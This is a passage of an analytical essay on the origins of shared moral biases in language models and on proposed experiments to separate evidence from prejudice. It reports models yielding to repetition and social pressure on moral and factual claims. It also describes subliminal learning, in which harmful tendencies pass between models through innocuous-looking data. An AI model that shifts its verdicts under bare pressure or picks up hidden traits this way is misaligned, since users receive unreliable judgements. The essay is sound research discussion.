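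The most widely reported candidate for a shared moral error is how models value lives. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome, with higher utilities for those the model chose more often. To compare lives, they varied the number and nationality of the people in the outcomes, then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, and lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India ranked higher still. They also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, which they thought might result from overlapping training data.

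Most people would call this ranking an error because nationality has no bearing on what a life is worth. A few would disagree, but two principles they might hold don't explain why Japan, which is rich and old, should rank above the United States. Someone who gives priority to the badly off might favour people in poor countries, and someone who counts years of life might favour countries with young populations. People who think we owe more to our compatriots would also object to placing Japan above the United States, at least for a model made in San Francisco.

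A more basic objection is that the models may not have these preferences at all. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out in 2025 that the method forces a choice. When they let GPT-4o say that it had no preference between the lives, it usually did. A slight tendency to pick one country's name over another's can turn into a large exchange rate if the model has to choose every time. This weakens the claim that GPT-4o values the lives unequally, but it does not explain why the forced choices favor some countries over others. Later that year, a blogger who writes as Arctotherium repeated the procedure with newer models. Most of them also ranked some groups of people above others, although xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to treating them alike.

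The ranking favours Nigerians over Americans, and that direction is the most useful clue to where it came from. English-language news covers American deaths far more fully than Nigerian ones, so a model that only learned how much attention different victims get should favour Americans. If the ranking is real, something else has probably reversed that preference. Later training against prejudice may have overcorrected, or the models may have learned from the many texts that urge readers to care more about distant strangers.

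### What post-training adds

If a shared bias comes from the pretraining text, it should be present before post-training begins. Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested this in a fourth study by comparing the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the pretrained model and with Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. They concluded that the omission and "no" biases probably arise when companies turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. Neither human text nor training on human choices seemed to be enough to produce them.

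This is the strongest evidence that post-training can create a moral bias that models from different companies share. The evidence is indirect for most of them, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their pretrained models, so researchers could examine only Llama's. The explanation is still plausible for the others. Companies train chatbots to avoid causing harm, and raters and written rules penalise harmful suggestions more reliably than harmful failures to suggest something. A model trained too strongly in this way would often answer "no" and would advise people to do nothing. The forecasting models leaned towards "yes", so a bias towards "no" is less likely to be general among language models.

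Scherrer and colleagues suspected post-training for a similar reason. The open models in their study were post-trained only on academic tasks, while most of the commercial ones were post-trained on human preferences. Both groups had learned from large amounts of human text, but six of the seven models with clear preferences in hard cases were commercial, and four of those six had very similar preferences. However, the commercial models were also much larger, and larger models may pick up more of the moral opinion in the text.

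In *Value Drifts* (2025), Mehar Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during post-training. The models mostly acquired these values while being trained to imitate example answers, and later training on preferred and rejected answers seldom changed them much. If that is typical, the people and models that write example answers influence a model's values more than the raters who compare answers afterwards. Companies that use the same public collections of examples would then give their models similar values without meaning to.

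Other evidence points back to pretraining. In probably the best-designed experiment on the question, reported in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky took models with different pretraining and swapped their post-training data. Across more than 30 cognitive biases, models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same post-training data. They also repeated the training with different random starting points and found that chance accounted for only some of the variation.

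These results are compatible. Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias, most of them unrelated to morality, while Cheung and colleagues measured the strength of two biases. Pretraining could determine which biases a model is prone to, and post-training could strengthen a few of them. The public example data in the swapping experiment also shaped moral advice much less than a company's safety training does. Nobody seems to have run the swapping experiment on moral verdicts.

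Comparing models trained on different languages adds a little evidence. MINT Research's survey cites a comparison in which models trained mainly on English expressed more individualistic moral views, while models trained mainly on Chinese gave more weight to family and social harmony. The pretraining text may explain this, but the companies that built the models also used different raters and had to follow different laws.

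### Copying between models

Distillation could spread a moral bias from one company's models to another's. If a model is trained on a million of another model's answers that advise caution, it will advise caution too. Traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them. In their experiments on *subliminal learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before, although nothing in the lists referred to animals. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

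Subliminal learning worked only when both models had started from the same or very similar internal numbers. Cloud and colleagues also proved mathematically that when two models start from the same point, a small enough step of training one on the other's outputs will generally make it more like that model in other respects too. Models that different companies train from scratch do not share a starting point, so subliminal learning probably explains little of the agreement between Claude and Gemini, for example. It could explain much of the resemblance between a company's own models, and filtering their training data for moral content would not prevent it.

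Ordinary distillation between companies may be common. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Discussion of the accusations is mostly about capabilities, but if the accusations are true, some of the moral agreement between Chinese and American models also comes from copying.

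The measured similarities do not closely match the accusation of distillation. In Kohli's panel, the pairs with the most similar errors were Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and then Mistral and DeepSeek. In Kirgis's study of moral ratings, DeepSeek's models were closer to ordinary Americans than the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were. If DeepSeek's models had copied all their moral views from OpenAI's, we would expect both to depart from human opinion together. But both studies tested older models, and a company can distil another model's mathematics or programming without copying much of its moral advice.

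Copying also happens unintentionally. Since 2022, people have posted a great deal of chatbot output on the web, and developers pretrain later models on it. A moral judgement that began in one company's post-training can then reach another company's model as if it were human text. The stage at which a bias appears is therefore weaker evidence of its origin, because a recent pretrained model may already have the biases of earlier chatbots.

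### How much of the agreement comes from human text

Models' agreement on easy cases probably comes mostly from human text. In the 2023 study, models with very different post-training mostly chose the decent option when one was obvious, and Alizadeh and colleagues elicited ordinary moral judgements from pretrained models. Post-training may make these judgements more consistent, but models can acquire them without it.

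On hard cases, by contrast, the four commercial models in the 2023 study had correlations of at least 0.75 with each other but at most 0.28 with the mostly open cluster. If the pretraining text was the main thing the two groups had in common, then 0.28 is a rough upper limit on the correlation that the text alone produced, and the text accounts for at most a little more than a third of the commercial models' agreement. The rest would come from whatever set those models apart, including their similar post-training and greater size. But larger models learn more of what the text contains, so if size was the main reason, the text accounts for more of the agreement than this estimate allows. The estimate also rests on a handful of models that nobody uses any more.

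The models' shared departures from human opinion support the same conclusion. Models resemble each other more than they resemble the people surveyed in their stronger omission bias, their habit of answering "no" and their low regard for loyalty. The low regard for loyalty could still come from the training text, because the people who wrote it may care less about loyalty than the living Americans surveyed. That explanation works less well for the "no" bias, which people did not show and which Cheung and colleagues traced to post-training.

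The moral views a model gets from post-training are still partly human. Raters and the people who write a company's rules learned their moral views from much the same culture that produced the pretraining text. But they are far fewer than the people who wrote that text, they work to similar instructions, and their employers have a commercial interest in answers that offend nobody and don't expose the company to blame. When leading models agree that a doctor should not help a dying patient end her life, the agreement may come from what writers concluded over centuries or from what a few companies considered safe to say.

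## Tests that could tell evidence from prejudice

To help tell whether a language model took evidence or prejudice from human text, researchers can change what it reads and see which of its verdicts change, since the verdicts alone cannot settle the question. Four such tests look promising: repeating a moral claim, removing verdicts from the training text, giving later facts to a model trained on old text, and challenging verdicts with counter-evidence. Researchers have run the first and last on factual questions, but the moral versions described here are proposals.

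### Repetition

Suppose a thousand websites reprint one essay arguing that it is wrong to read a dead parent's diary. All the copies contain the same argument, so the later ones should hardly change the view of someone who weighs evidence. But someone who judges a claim by how often they have heard it will grow more confident with each copy.

People often treat repeated claims from one source almost as if they came from independent sources. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people news articles about Japan's economy, four predicting that it would keep improving and one that it would not. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts for some readers and the same expert for others. A comparison group read only one article on each side. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers who saw four experts cited were 15 points more confident than the comparison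 group, and readers who saw one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident.

Most readers could pick out the experts they had read about, so forgetfulness does not explain this. Readers might have assumed that four journalists would not all rely on a bad expert, so Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax. The result was nearly the same. In another version, they first asked people which kind of agreement was more believable, and half chose agreement between articles with different sources. Even among these people, the effects of the two kinds of agreement did not differ significantly. But the increases were 20 points for different experts and 14 for a single expert, and the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

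People were much better at telling agreement from repetition when the articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a high school. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one witness quoted four times raised it by 4. Anyone at the school could have seen a bear, but nobody can check whether a tax will work just by looking. Moral claims seem more like claims about the tax, so the people who wrote moral text may often have mistaken repetition for agreement themselves.

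Later experiments found limits to the illusion. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence whether they cited one expert or several. After that, only new experts did. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types* (2024), Alister, Ransom and colleagues used 60 claims, some of them matters of preference, such as whether flying is a better superpower than invisibility. Agreement persuaded people more when a claim was likely to have a true answer. Only about a third of people responded to whether the sources were independent, and a quarter of those found a repeated source more persuasive than independent ones.

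People seem able to recognise that one source depends on another, but have difficulty taking this into account. *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence* (Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2024) described a doctor who had read a colleague's diagnosis before agreeing with it. People recognised the dependence when asked, but mostly gave the second diagnosis as much weight as an independent one. They do better when the sources share a background. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020), people trusted a group of sources less after learning that they had all gone to the same poor school.

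Some language models are also easy to sway. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models false claims about invented people, so that the models could judge the claims only by the news reports in the prompt. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one story | Three rewordings |
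|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exact copies little extra weight but accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. With the note, it rejected every claim, including true ones, even though it accepted most claims based on a single report. So it treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one source.

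Newer models can weight related reports almost perfectly if they are told how the reports arose. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests this with problems that have an exact answer. Two sources each make three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. If a source's three reports agree, they should count as three independent reports when their errors are unrelated and as one when their errors always coincide. At two levels of dependence in between, they should count as 1.70 and 1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly these weights. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three reports whose errors always coincide as 2.9 independent ones.

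Those prompts stated every probability, so the task was more like doing arithmetic than interpreting a large body of writing. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. This drop isn't a failure of reasoning, since nobody could reliably match the exact answer without the figures, but moral text doesn't come with such figures either.

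Repetition during training may work differently. Metales and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Churina and colleagues, who continued pretraining Qwen models on text with a growing share of false claims. The models' beliefs flipped much more often as that share rose. In Metales and colleagues' own simulation, however, repetition added little after the first reading. A small model that learned from every copy of a false claim absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people, and one that learned each claim only once absorbed 83%.

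A moral version could start with several copies of one pretrained model that has no firm view about reading a dead parent's diary. Each copy would train further on the same amount of text, which would include one of the following:

- the essay once;
- the essay and a thousand rewordings of it that add no argument;
- the essay and one new consideration, such as a daughter's account of what reading the diary did to her family.

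If L is the log-odds that the model condemns reading the diary, the result to look at is

(L after rewordings − L after the essay alone) / (L after the new consideration − L after the essay alone)

The ratio should be close to 0 for a model that weighs evidence and well above 1 for a model that repeats what it has read most often. It is meaningful only if the new consideration is strong enough to shift the model's judgment.

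The most serious threat to this test is that a pretrained model may shift toward condemning the act simply because it has become better at predicting text, since after a thousand condemnations another really is more likely to come next. Researchers would therefore also need to ask the model separately what most writers think and whether the act is wrong. A moderate shift can also be reasonable if the people who reprinted the essay thought it over first, so the rewordings should come from a source that reprints everything it receives.

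A model that passed would have shown that it reads carefully. It could still be a careful reader of a prejudiced library.

### Removal

The removal test would delete explicit verdicts from the training text to check whether a model reaches them anyway. A filter would remove sentences that judge conduct and leave descriptions of what people did and what it was like for those affected. For example, it would remove the plantation owner's defence of selling the child from his diary but leave his remark that the mother screamed all night. A second model of the same design would train on the same library with an equal amount of text deleted at random.

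A model trained on text without moral verdicts would not be able to give one. Researchers could teach it the word "wrong" with a few hundred examples about theft and fraud, then test it on cruelty, slavery and the treatment of prisoners. They should also test it on etiquette, such as which fork to use, and on known prejudices, such as the belief that people of different races should not marry.

If moral text gives models evidence, verdicts about serious harm should return, and those about forks and interracial marriage should not. On the prejudice view, the model's verdicts came from those stated in the text, so either few return without them or the prejudices return too. The second outcome is possible. Caliskan and colleagues recovered a racial prejudice from which words occur near each other, and a newspaper that reports one group's crimes more often than another's can pass on a prejudice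 without judging anybody. The test is therefore informative only if it compares which verdicts return, not just how many.

If text helps make moral claims true, some verdicts should disappear for a different reason. For example, no description of the house or the daughter could settle whether a deathbed promise lapses after a year of mourning. But moral realists can accept this too, so the removal test does little to distinguish the two views.

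Several experiments are similar to this one. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues further trained models using only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example named it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but it shows that a model can infer something its new training text doesn't state. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of pretraining data. The resulting models lacked that knowledge but performed as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data, so filtering out a whole topic is practical.

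Filtering out verdicts is harder because many words both describe and judge. "Murder", "betray" and "cruel" describe what someone did and also condemn it, so deleting every such word would remove much of the account of what happened. People also express judgements through their actions, so a court record that reports a hanging conveys a verdict on the crime. Researchers could train models on text filtered more and more strictly and see at what point each verdict disappears.

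The test also needs a factual comparison. The same filter could remove every statement that smoking causes cancer and leave the medical records of smokers. If the model then couldn't work out that smoking is dangerous, its failure to work out that flogging is wrong would tell us little about morality.

Training models from scratch is expensive, but a method that Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic presented in 2023 offers an approximation. It estimates which training passages most influence a large model's answer. For a moral verdict, it could estimate whether the influential passages are mostly other verdicts or mostly accounts of what happened. Farid and colleagues traced moral answers and found matching passages, but a passage can resemble an answer without having influenced it.

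### Forecast

Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, defended spanking on the grounds that it keeps a child from doing worse. Researchers could give Talkie later research on how spanked children behave, or have it reason at length about conflicts between its own principles, and see whether its answer changes. They would keep the model and question the same. For comparison, they would give it equally long material from the same later period that had nothing to do with children.

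If old text contains good moral evidence along with bad verdicts, facts and reflection should often bring the model closer to later views. If the text mainly passed on prejudice, we should expect the model to keep its verdict and give a new reason for it.

This differs from forecasting opinion. A model might correctly predict that most people in 2000 would accept interracial marriage without identifying any reason to accept it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* measured how well models estimate opinion, not whether they can identify such reasons. ProgressGym has a closer aim, but its models already had information about later events.

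A vintage model might also fail because it is weak at reasoning, which a question from geology would help to check. In 1930 most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, but they changed their minds in the 1960s because of magnetic measurements of the ocean floor. If Talkie were given those measurements and still rejected the theory, its failure to change its answer about spanking would not be a sign of prejudice.

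The choice of facts could decide the result in advance, because we know which findings changed people's minds and would naturally pick those. To counter this, historians sympathetic to each side could choose half of the material each. Later text that leaked into the training data, and Claude's influence on Talkie's chat version, could also make it look as though the model had arrived at modern moral views independently.

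Scoring a model's moral answers by their agreement with present opinion is circular. Suppose present opinion is right on 90 of 100 moral questions. A model that reasoned its way to the truth on all 100 would score 90, while a model that merely picked up our opinions would score 100. The better model would score lower because it was right on the 10 questions that present opinion gets wrong.

Past examiners would have had the same problem. Respectable opinion about sex in Britain became stricter between the late eighteenth century and the Victorian period. A Victorian who ran this test on a model trained on earlier text would have counted this growing strictness as moral progress.

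Alternatively, researchers could give Talkie, the Polish models and the Classical Chinese model the same facts and measure whether their verdicts converge. They wouldn't need to know the right answers. But a one-sided selection of facts would also make the verdicts converge, and so might the evolved human psychology behind all three bodies of writing. Convergence also wouldn't reveal errors that all three traditions shared from the start.

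### Counter-evidence

The best guide for the last test is *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), in which small language models answered each medical exam question eight times. In the main experiment, which used the MedQA exam set, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them. A single model gave all eight answers, so this is like asking one witness eight times.

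For each unanimous answer, the model wrote search queries for evidence against it. A search system retrieved up to eight documents, and the model answered eight more times using them. Across three exam sets, the new majority answer differed from the original in 14.0 to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong and 3.3 to 5.5% of cases where it was correct. In one question, a man who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed pneumonia, and all eight answers named a bacterium typical of infections caught outside hospital. After the model read about infections caught in hospital, all eight new answers named the correct bacterium.

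Wang and colleagues then separated the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure, using the 746 MedQA questions:

| What the model received | Wrong answers that changed | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence, with an instruction to play devil's advocate | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence, with a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents, with the devil's advocate instruction | 1.0% | 0.2% |
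| The devil's advocate instruction alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The content of the documents therefore caused nearly all the changes. The test is still a weak detector of mistakes. The model kept 86 of its 100 wrong answers and about 619 of its 646 correct ones. Keeping an answer after the challenge lowers the probability that it is wrong only from 13.4% to about 12.2%. A change is more informative, raising the probability that the original answer was wrong to about 34%, but most of the answers the model changed were right. Other models may change both wrong and correct answers more readily. Llama 3.1 changed 54.2% of its wrong answers on one exam set, but up to 28.3% of its correct ones.

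A moral version could use the verdict that four commercial models shared in 2023, against helping a terminally ill mother end her life. Researchers would put the same case to a model in several conditions:

- with relevant facts against its verdict, such as records suggesting that legal safeguards for assisted dying had worked;
- with relevant facts in favour of its verdict, such as records suggesting that relatives had put patients under pressure;
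- with unrelated facts of the same length;
- with bare pressure, such as a user who says that everyone disagrees;
- with no addition, to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.

A model that weighs evidence should shift its verdict in the direction the relevant facts support and keep it unchanged in the other conditions. A prejudiced model should keep its verdict whatever the facts are, and it may also replace its reasons as they fail. In a 2000 study, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told people about a brother and sister who slept together once, secretly and without harm. Many people kept condemning them after admitting they could give no reason. Researchers could ask a model for its reason first, supply evidence against that reason, and count how often the model keeps its verdict but gives a new reason.

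The separation matters because pressure alone may move models on moral questions. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cites research by Geng and colleagues finding that models tend to shift their moral or political positions after discussions with other models or exposure to opposing views. Such a shift could be a response to a good argument or mere compliance. Post-training can also make a model agreeable or keep it to a company's policy, so the test should include pretrained models where available.

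Wang and colleagues could compare wrong answers with correct ones because the medical exams came with an answer key. Ethics has no such key, so the moral version of the test can show only that a verdict responds to relevant facts, and people may disagree about which facts are relevant. Someone who thinks ending a life is wrong in itself can accept every statistic about safeguards and keep the same verdict without contradicting themselves. That person may be mistaken, but their failure to respond to the statistics doesn't show it.

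### A standard to calibrate against

All four tests depend on some prior moral judgement. We have to decide that a daughter's distress is a consideration and a reprint is not, that a belief about interracial marriage is a prejudice, that later views are an improvement, or that suffering is relevant to how we should treat the dying. A sceptic will object that this is circular, because we can't use human moral judgement to check whether human moral judgement is reliable.

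The usual reply is that every method of finding things out starts this way. The philosopher William Alston argued that we cannot show that our senses are reliable without relying on them at some point. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes a more encouraging example from science. To mark a scale on a thermometer, people needed something that always has the same temperature, but they had no thermometer to check it with. They accepted the first instruments partly because the readings roughly agreed with touch. They could then use thermometers to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice, but a thermometer shows that the water's temperature hasn't changed. Thermometers also showed that the temperature of boiling water, which had been used to mark their scales, varies, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam instead.

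Moral tests could begin in the same way, with judgements that almost nobody disputes, such as that torturing a child for fun is wrong. If a method got one of these wrong, we would reject it. If it got many of them right, we might trust it enough to use it to correct some of our other judgements.

This reply shows that relying on some moral judgements is not a special defect of moral tests, but it doesn't show that those judgements are good. Thermometers gained support from outside the original judgements, because mercury, alcohol and air all expand with heat regardless of what people judge. The methods for checking a language model's morals draw on human ratings, human arguments and other models, all of which may share a bias. By Sunkavalli's proof, such a bias would be indistinguishable from quality.

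A method may also succeed on easy cases but fail on hard ones. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and matched his scale to the Fahrenheit scale at lower temperatures. By his figures, cast iron melted at nearly 18,000 degrees Fahrenheit, about eight times the true temperature. Similarly, a method that is right about torturing children could be badly wrong about euthanasia or the treatment of animals.

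The sceptic's best case is a community that starts from different moral judgements. The caste society imagined earlier could calibrate its tests with the judgement that lower castes must obey, find that models trained on its literature pass, and conclude that the literature is sound. We would object that its standards are prejudiced, and its members would say the same about ours, whereas there was no comparable dispute about whether ice is colder than fire.

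Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass did not, so he could tell that they could not all be accurate without knowing the true temperature. Models are similarly inconsistent when they answer "no" to two opposite wordings of the same moral choice, or change their verdict under pressure that adds no new reasons. But these checks can't detect a prejudice that is completely consistent.

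The table applies only if each test has passed its factual comparison and both sides accept the judgements used to calibrate it. Its last column often shows little change because constructivists and realists expect many of the same results.

| Result | Text gives models evidence | Text gives models prejudice | Text helps make moral claims true |
|---|---|---|---|
| New considerations change verdicts, and rewordings hardly do | Raises confidence | Lowers | Little change |
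| Rewordings change verdicts as much as new considerations do | Lowers | Raises | Little change |
| After removal, verdicts about harm return without the prejudices | Raises | Lowers | Little change |
| After removal, prejudices return as readily as verdicts about harm | Lowers | Raises | Little change |
| Given the same facts, models from different traditions converge | Raises | Lowers | Raises for idealised agreement, lowers for relativism |
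| Given the same facts, each model keeps its tradition's verdicts | Lowers | Raises | Raises for relativism |
| Relevant facts change verdicts, and pressure does not | Raises | Lowers | Little change |
| Verdicts survive the loss of every reason given for them | Lowers | Raises | Lowers where truth depends on argument |
| Pressure changes verdicts as much as relevant facts do | Lowers | Little change | Little change |
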